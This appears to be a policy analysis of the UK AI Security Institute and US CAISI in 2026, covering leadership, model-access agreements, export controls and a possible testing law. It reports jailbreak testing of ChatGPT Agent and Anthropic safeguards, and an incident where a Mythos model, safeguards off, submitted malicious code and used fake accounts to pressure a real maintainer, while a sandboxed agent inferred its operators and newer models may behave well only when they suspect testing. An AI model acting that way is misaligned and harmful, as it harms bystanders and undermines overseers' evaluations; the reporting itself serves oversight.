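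Scientific leaders have left too. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist in mid-2026, but by November the institute's careers page listed him as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Such departures matter more than changes of director if companies cooperate partly because they respect the people doing the tests.

The institute's connection to the Prime Minister has survived two changes in who holds the office, but its form has changed. Under Sunak it ran through the chair. Under Keir Starmer it also ran through Leung, who became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. Transformer pointed out that the institute was then no longer her sole focus. Giving a senior member of staff a second role advising the Prime Minister can leave them less time for the institute.

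Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said she would stay on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the new taskforce, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford. In late November, de Zoete and Burnikell addressed the Prime Minister directly in a public letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Few heads of units their size would do that, so the institute evidently still has a connection to the Prime Minister.

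### Hogarth's shares in Anthropic

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the main companies whose models the institute tests. According to the New York Times, he sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the decision "expensive" and said it hadn't been trivial for someone with a mortgage.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion, 225 times as much. A holding worth £100,000 then could have grown to £22.5 million, or somewhat less after allowing for the new shares the company issued. Nobody could have trusted a chair with that much at stake to oversee tests of the company, however honest he was.

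Selling the shares is a stronger remedy than those used in the other British cases. The Vaccine Taskforce relied on a register of interests, and ARIA relied on its chair staying out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Stepping aside suits a body that deals with Anthropic occasionally, but it would not have worked for the chair of an institute that deals with the company all the time.

Selling the shares removed only Hogarth's financial interest. He would still know people at the company and presumably still held some of the beliefs that had led him to invest. The institute's other leaders have similar histories; Leung, for example, ran a team at OpenAI. Hiring people who understand the companies tends to bring such ties, and no disclosure rule removes them. Hogarth also sold after he had joined, so he held the shares for at least part of his time in the job. A stricter rule would have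 required him to sell them first.

### Praise from inside the government

Much of what the government publishes about the institute mixes figures with praise. In the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026), for example, its top official called the institute "the leading government capability in the world" for AI safety research. According to the next sentence, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff. These figures show the institute's size and activity, but they don't establish that it leads the world.

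In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote of the "incredibly unique team of talent" he had joined. Leung said that the new hiring process had brought in world-class specialists. In the same article, the head of the Civil Service Commission praised the cooperation between the two bodies. All of this may be true. The commission's praise is slightly stronger evidence than the rest because its job is to stop departments from abusing exceptions, but it was also describing its own pilot.

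Outside praise isn't always independent either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, call the institute "highly effective". They link to the Civil Service Commission's article for the institute's success in attracting talent, and to DSIT's annual report for the flaws the institute has found.

In the same annual report, the department placed the institute under an aim called "technology you can trust", which had only one key indicator, the percentage of adults who had recently seen potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That figure was 68% in mid-2024 and 66% a year later, and it would have been the same however well or badly the institute did its work.

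### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham's new government announced another AI taskforce on 24 July 2026, as it broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says the new body will learn from the Vaccine Taskforce, which had shown what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could do. Unlike the 2023 taskforce, the new body directs the government's whole AI strategy and is supposed to spread the use of AI through public services and help the economy grow.

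Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. The announcement says he is best known for his "leadership" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which overstates his role. Kate Bingham chaired the taskforce in 2020, and people usually credit that job with its success. Vallance was then the government's chief scientific adviser and chaired the taskforce's board of experts, so he knows at first hand how it worked.

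The new taskforce's lines of authority are unclear. Vallance reports to the Prime Minister, but the taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to the announcement, Narayan will lead it, but in August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would. Responsibilities in the Vaccine Taskforce were also unclear at first, but it could work despite some confusion because everyone involved wanted the same thing.

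The taskforce and the institute now both belong to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. But the announcement gave the taskforce no budget of its own, no numerical target and no power to instruct other departments. It will have to persuade them to cooperate, and some of the bodies it would most need are in those departments. Computer Weekly reported that the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services, was moving to the culture department, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, to the business department.

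Coleman and Lawrence, one of whom is a former Treasury adviser, want to give the AI taskforce more authority. They attribute the Vaccine Taskforce's success to measurable aims, a protected budget, quick approval by ministers, powers that reached across departments, and a willingness to take risks. They propose that the AI taskforce aim to secure guaranteed long-term British access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament. For this, it would get a protected budget, permission to take risks, and the power to direct departments that hold up progress, such as those for energy and housing.

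Coleman and Lawrence's central idea is that Britain should offer AI companies good terms for building data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models. The state could then withhold those terms as leverage, as the vaccine buyers could withhold their orders. This might not be enough when a foreign government restricts access. In June 2026 an American export control cut off British users' access to two Anthropic models for three weeks, and a contract with Anthropic couldn't have overridden it. Coleman and Lawrence reply that companies that had invested in Britain would have a reason to lobby their own government.

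The Covid evidence most strongly supports the protected budget, because the vaccine team could work much more easily with its long funding commitment than the antivirals team could with its single-year budget. The case for a measurable aim is also good, but "guaranteed access" is much harder to measure than doses. A signed agreement would look like success, but nobody would know how useful it was until the next dispute.

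The Vaccine Taskforce is a weaker precedent for powers over departments than Coleman and Lawrence suggest. It depended on other parts of government for money and licences, and got its way mostly because hardly anyone there opposed having vaccines. Data centres compete with housing and factories for electricity and land, so some departments will have good reasons to resist. An AI taskforce may therefore need more formal authority than the Vaccine Taskforce had.

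A measurable aim could also cause trouble for the institute. If ministers judged the taskforce by how quickly public services adopted AI, a critical report on a widely used model would count against the taskforce, and the testers who wrote it would now work in the same office. Sharing an office could equally make the tests more useful, because an office that decides which AI the government uses is the kind of committed customer that many ARPA-style projects lacked. Burnham could get more of this benefit by letting the institute publish its findings without the taskforce's approval, and by requiring the taskforce to explain in writing any decision to go ahead despite a serious warning.

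## What the UK institute may test and what its findings change

The UK institute has good staff, a steady budget and a connection to the Prime Minister, but no right to test anything. It sees an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and the American government interrupted that arrangement twice in 2026. Companies have still changed some products because of the institute's findings, and in November the institute helped change what the Prime Minister said about AI.

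### One test from start to finish

One of the best-documented UK tests is of ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI began working with the institute on the product's safeguards in May 2025, released it in July and described the collaboration in September. The institute mainly looked for ways round the safeguards that stop users from getting help with biological weapons.

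OpenAI gave the testers far more access than a customer gets. They could try safeguards that the company hadn't released, switch some of them off, and use a variant of the model that didn't refuse requests. They could also read the company's internal rules on what to block and the written reasoning of the monitoring system that applied them. That reasoning let them see why a request got through, so they didn't have to guess what to try next.

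In each round, the testers reported a way to bypass the safeguards, OpenAI's engineers changed the safeguards, and the testers attacked the new version. They found seven "universal" attacks, which work for almost any forbidden question, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The company said some of these reports led to software fixes, and others to changes in how it enforced its rules or trained its filters.

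OpenAI's description doesn't mention access to the model's weights or training data. Without the training data, a tester can't be sure whether a model solved a problem by reasoning or had already seen a similar one. It is also harder to tell whether training has taught the model to behave well only when it recognises a test.

No law or published agreement sets a minimum time for UK tests. When the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, they warned that their time was limited and that longer tests might find more.

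The company can also keep improving a model after handing it over. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* says the institute later reported a substantial gap between the early version it had first tested and a later one.

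The company gets the findings while it can still act on them, and the AI Security Institute can brief ministers and security officials. The public sees much less, and the institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive.

The company alone decides whether to release the model. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that the institute thought might seriously help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Narayan, the AI minister, answered that AI should be regulated "at the point of use" and pointed to laws covering particular sectors, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such laws may help once a model is in use, but they don't let the institute block its release.

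### From a summit pledge to written agreements

In June 2023 Sunak said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models. At Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The government had decided it couldn't wait for a law. According to UK Parliament records, a witness told MPs that new models would arrive within six months, while legislation took about a year on average.

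The promises soon proved unreliable. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute hadn't been able to test some developers' models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

The arrangements then became more formal. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025, OpenAI did so in July, and Google DeepMind signed one with the institute in December. These documents state intentions and create no enforceable right of access to a model. They probably still help, because staff on both sides can settle security and confidentiality once rather than at each launch.

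It is hard to measure how well access worked even before the interruptions of 2026. Google DeepMind gave the institute Gemini 3 before its release. Asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. The government said in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and the department's next annual report gave much the same number. The government publishes no count of access requests, so these figures don't show what share of requests led to tests.

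### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. Selected organisations could use the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the UK institute, the US government and other testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal way round them.

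Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower method that got Fable to look for software flaws and write attacks that exploited them, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable or Mythos, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

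Anthropic objected that the order didn't explain the security concern. It believed the government was worried about a method that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which rival models could also do. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order allowing federal officials to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Companies could choose whether to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

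The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had added filters that blocked Amazon's method in most cases. It also promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

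The UK institute had done its pre-release work on Fable by the time the order arrived, so it lost only the chance to do follow-up tests. The wider risk to Britain, Key (2026) argued in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, was that companies building products on American models would fall behind if such bans became frequent. When the Business and Trade Committee asked Narayan on 8 July how Britain could reduce its dependence, he talked about securing enough computer chips, finding more suppliers and building British strengths in selected areas. Those measures might give Britain bargaining power in several years, but they wouldn't help the institute get access to models in the meantime.

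Nobody outside the US government could easily predict when it might do this again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile. In August, US senators were still asking what standards the administration used to restrict a model or foreigners' access to it, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office.

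### The White House request of September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute. Comparable American organisations did get access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, although the MPs' findings of 2024 suggest that others had done so and received less attention. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

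On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and Burnham met in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the three models launched on 22 September among those affected.

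The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the UK test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished testing it. Anthropic appeared to comply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

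On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that companies could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, so it isn't clear why the administration reversed the decision.

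Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. If it did so for the same reason, the interruption with Anthropic lasted 40 days.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Legal order | Request |
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, possibly Mythos 5.1 |
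| Who lost access | At first, every customer | The UK institute, before release |
| Length | 18 days | 17 days between press reports |
| How it ended | New safeguards and promises to the US government | A reversal with no public explanation |

Expertise and goodwill were of almost no help to the institute in June. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it, because refusing would have broken American law. The institute's work on Fable's safeguards didn't protect the model either.

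The companies could have refused in September, but the government had switched off two of Anthropic's models three months earlier, and Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the voluntary access model described earlier, another government's displeasure is an added deterrent to sharing. In this case, that deterrent probably outweighed anything the institute could offer by being better at testing.

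The UK institute's expertise may have helped end the September interruption. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the institute had more overall capacity than the US centre, so American officials had something to lose by excluding it. That is a plausible reason for the reversal, but no evidence has emerged to confirm it.

### Flaws fixed and launches that went ahead

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT Agent are one of the two best public examples of the institute's influence on a company. The other comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2025 that British and American government testers had found a universal attack that hid harmful requests in disguised text. Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its safeguards in response, because patching that one attack would not have stopped similar ones.

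Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The two companies' accounts are better evidence of the institute's influence than that total, because they describe what the companies changed. Each company also makes the slightly embarrassing admission that outsiders beat its defences. But companies choose which cases to publish, and neither account shows how soon the company's own staff would have found the same flaw.

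Weeks of expert attacks before a release evidently can't rule out a successful new attack a few days later. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch, even though testers had already spent thousands of hours testing them. Anthropic had said in advance that narrow ways around them would probably exist, so the testers hadn't exactly failed.

No company has publicly said it delayed a release because of a UK finding. Fixing a filter is much less disruptive than missing a launch date, so the known cases show influence over decisions that were fairly easy for the companies to make. The clearest delay of 2026, to GPT-5.6, came from a request by the US government, which had just shown it was prepared to use its legal powers.

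Critics sometimes blame the institute for harms it may have had no chance to prevent. The MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The government won't say whether xAI gave the institute its latest model, and a test for weapons and hacking might not have covered such images anyway. Her example is better evidence of gaps in voluntary testing than of poor testing by the institute.

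The Mythos Preview evaluation had a different kind of influence, which was to interest other governments, according to Liz Kendall, then technology secretary. She said later that month that many of them wanted to learn from the institute. She planned to work more closely on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Their interest is only a first step, but the evaluation gave these governments information about a dangerous ability in a model that most of them couldn't test themselves.

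### Inspect, the software that others use

The institute has probably influenced other testers more than it has influenced companies. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its testing software, free for anyone to use. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure that gets the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. Researchers can keep all three the same and change only the model, which makes it easier to compare models from different companies or repeat someone else's test.

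Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Nobody has to use it, and switching tools takes effort, so its adoption is good evidence that testers find it useful, though it doesn't show that their tests have made any model safer.

Inspect also depends much less on companies' goodwill. A tester can run it on an open-weight model, or on any commercial model after release, and the White House request did not affect it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new testing firms and give the institute a lasting role in the field. This would need steady government support, because the institute would have to maintain the software for outsiders as well as its own staff.

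### The test that reached a stranger

One of the institute's own tests went wrong in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. The institute says no harm resulted.

Testers need to switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do, and internet access can make a test more realistic, but combining the two was risky. The AI Security Institute already had some reason to be cautious. In April it had reported a test in which it put an AI agent in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from outside systems. The agent still named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. It didn't attack anybody, but it showed that agents could learn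 more from a test environment than staff intended.

In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which its researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, but when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may partly reflect suspicion. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

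A test that only asked the model for its opinion would therefore have been falsely reassuring. But the maintainer of the software project had never agreed to take part in the experiment. The institute deserves credit for investigating and publishing what happened. AI companies had similar accidents that summer, so containing these agents is evidently difficult. Still, the institute would be in a weak position to criticise a company's precautions if this happened again.

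It isn't clear who would check whether the institute had improved its own. Parliament could, but it has had trouble even arranging a meeting. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute eventually offered a date when MPs were away, according to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. The committee wanted to discuss AI and business, not the accident, but an institute that asks companies for access ought to answer MPs faster.

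### The letter of 29 November

The clearest public example of the institute's influence on ministers is the letter its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. They wrote that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, and that this might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

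The letter also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes it as warning of "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. No single test could have established this judgement, because it was about the direction of the whole industry.

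Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published that afternoon. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement under Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He proposed four principles for the agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

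The letter can't have caused all this by itself, because it arrived only a day before the speech. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter. Officials had probably prepared most of the announcement already. But Burnham did credit the institute, along with conversations with AI companies and other leaders, in the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also praised Sunak for setting up the institute.

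Private briefings may have mattered more than the letter, since the Prime Minister's Office says the institute's staff had talked to Burnham over the preceding days. The public letter from government experts also made it easier for him to raise an alarming subject without seeming to exaggerate. This influenced what the government says and puts on its agenda. But most of what Burnham announced was a plan to discuss rules, and he asked companies to be transparent without requiring it.

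### Whether Britain should compel access

Governments have considered a law several times. The Labour government elected in 2024 agreed to put the institute on a statutory footing, but aimed to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. This could have given the institute a permanent basis in law without obliging any company to hand over a model. In July 2025 a minister, when asked about statutory powers, repeated that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By August 2026, after the summer's accidents with AI agents, Narayan was still defending voluntary testing but wouldn't rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*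 (2026).

Supporters of a testing law argue that voluntary testing fails when it is most needed, because a company with something to hide can refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, also says that nobody has a duty to act on the risks the UK institute finds. The group wants a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when a model causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Giving these powers to a separate regulator might let the UK institute's researchers keep their good relations with company engineers.

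The case against compulsion rests partly on those relations. A minister told Parliament that developers respected the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A company that had to comply might send only the required model, through its lawyers. OpenAI gave the ChatGPT Agent testers unreleased safeguards, internal rules and quick answers, and a law couldn't easily force a company to be that helpful. Legislators would also struggle to define the right kind of access in terms that would still make sense two years later.

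The argument that compulsion would make AI companies less cooperative is plausible but untested in Britain. Drug companies must submit their trial data to a regulator, and they still talk to its staff voluntarily because they want approval. AI companies might do the same if a regulator could delay a launch. The European Union already has legal powers to examine models, so its experience should eventually show whether compulsion has this effect.

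A British law wouldn't have helped in June, because it can't require an American company to break American law. It might have helped in September, when the White House made a request, because a company could have declined more easily by pointing to a legal duty in a country where it wanted to sell its models. The American government might still have retaliated against Britain or turned its request into an order.

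Some analysts doubt that Britain can rely on early access for long, with or without a law. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that depends on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal counts against the strongest version of his view, but it only restored the companies' freedom to share models and did not require them to.

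A law could set a minimum and leave the rest voluntary. Any company planning to sell a frontier model in Britain might have to give the institute the version it intends to sell a few weeks before release, and report major changes afterwards. The company could still offer unreleased safeguards or internal documents, as it does now. The law could also stop companies from removing important findings from published reports. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. In September 2026 such a law would probably have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which had weaker safeguards than the public version, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

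## Comparisons between national AI bodies

The UK institute's two most important counterparts, the US centre and the EU AI Office, have advantages it lacks. The US centre belongs to the government that can give orders to most of the leading AI companies, though it has gained surprisingly little from this so far. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model by law, but its powers have applied only since August 2026.

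### A testing unit inside a standards agency

The US centre is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards since 1901 and has almost no regulatory role. NIST is a sensible place to develop tests because companies are used to trusting its measurements, but it has no tradition of telling companies to hold back products.

The centre's priorities also go well beyond testing. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five: supporting AI adoption across the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing can serve most of these aims, but a finding that made foreign customers nervous about an American model would work against the first two.

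Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, is the centre's head of AI safety, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. The centre also has some freedom in hiring. An advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website, offered a technical post under "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when it faces a severe shortage of candidates. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invited experts to join as guest researchers.

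Direct hiring saves time but doesn't raise salaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase UK staff also use about their own jobs.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The shortage of money therefore began under President Biden and didn't result from the Trump administration's approach to AI safety.

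Published comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer gave the UK institute almost six times as much money as the US centre, while the figure from ABC News implies eight times. Most of the difference comes from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which Transformer counts and ABC News does not. The UK institute's £66 million is worth about $89 million, so the ratios are

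89 ÷ 10 ≈ 9 without the loan, and 89 ÷ 15 ≈ 6 with it.

If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including taxes, equipment and office space, $10 million pays for 33 of them and leaves almost nothing for computing power. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times that many staff.

Few people in Congress seem to oppose giving the centre more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, though the committee's senior Democrat said she would have voted for it. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that caps spending in bills, in this case at $20 million. In July Kratsios agreed that the centre could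 use more money, but by November its budget hadn't risen.

### What the testing agreements provide

The centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, so the centre now has agreements with five developers.

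NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre can test models before and after release, and that companies frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part. This helps with questions about weapons, because testers who can't discuss secret designs can't easily judge whether a model's answer is correct and dangerous or merely sounds convincing.

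By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies hadn't released. The UK institute, which has several times as much money, says it has tested more than 30 models. The figures may not be comparable, since testing one model twice could count as two evaluations. Even so, lack of money evidently hasn't kept the American centre from getting models to test.

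It is harder to find out what the tests changed. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable. They list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. The American findings may have been secret, or the centre may have concentrated on measuring what the models could do. Anthropic did credit testers from both governments when it redesigned part of its safeguards in 2025, so the US centre's work has changed at least one product. But there is much less public evidence of the US centre's influence on companies than of the UK institute's.

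It became harder to check in May, when the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, then dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days in, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose someone else before it had finished hiring him. The article first said that Burns would leave the centre, but a correction withdrew this.

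Burns knew the leading companies from the inside, which made him a good candidate under Evans's theory of embedded autonomy. In Britain, Hogarth dealt with his ties to Anthropic by selling his shares, but a researcher can't undo past employment in the same way. If a government treats past work at one of the main developers as disqualifying, it rules out many of the people who understand frontier models and gives future candidates reason to doubt whether they should leave their jobs for a government post.

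The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his main job. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

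Testing continued under all of them, according to Transformer's sources, so the turnover may have harmed the centre's standing in Washington more than its laboratory work. The export controls of June 2026 are the best evidence of its low standing. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, and Fall received a briefing and later held technical meetings with the company. But the decision came out of a struggle between people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

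The UK institute suffered no comparable loss of influence under its interim director. During that period, its chief technology officer was also advising the Prime Minister. Having a permanent director may matter less than having someone ministers already listen to.

### The reports that stopped

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that gave an important job to other agencies. According to a letter from the Republican senator Budd (2026) to two White House officials, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

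A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

The centre can evidently still publish methods, and at least one report on a foreign model, so ABC News was too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In July the centre published its joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, the Chinese model. NIST's news list includes that assessment and new guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. In late November the centre asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI model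 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

The pause even affected work that the administration had asked for. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained, citing press reports, that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered this. He asked the commerce secretary to explain by 1 September the halt and the loss of both directors.

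One reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. Budd accepted that the NSA has expertise the centre needs, and asked only that the government let the two work together and publish research "to the extent possible". A summary of what testers tried and how far the model got would usually reveal much less than a description of the methods, and the UK institute has continued to publish such summaries.

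The pause also leaves companies free to describe the government's findings themselves. When Anthropic's models came back online, the company said that researchers from the US centre had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The safeguards may well have been that strong, but customers couldn't look up which attacks the researchers had tried, how long they had spent or whether they would have used the word "extraordinarily" themselves. Wählisch describes this as a general problem, in which a company can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was good enough.

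### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked companies the month before to keep new models from the UK institute. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions.

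A few weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could politicise judgements about hacking and biological weapons, and that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

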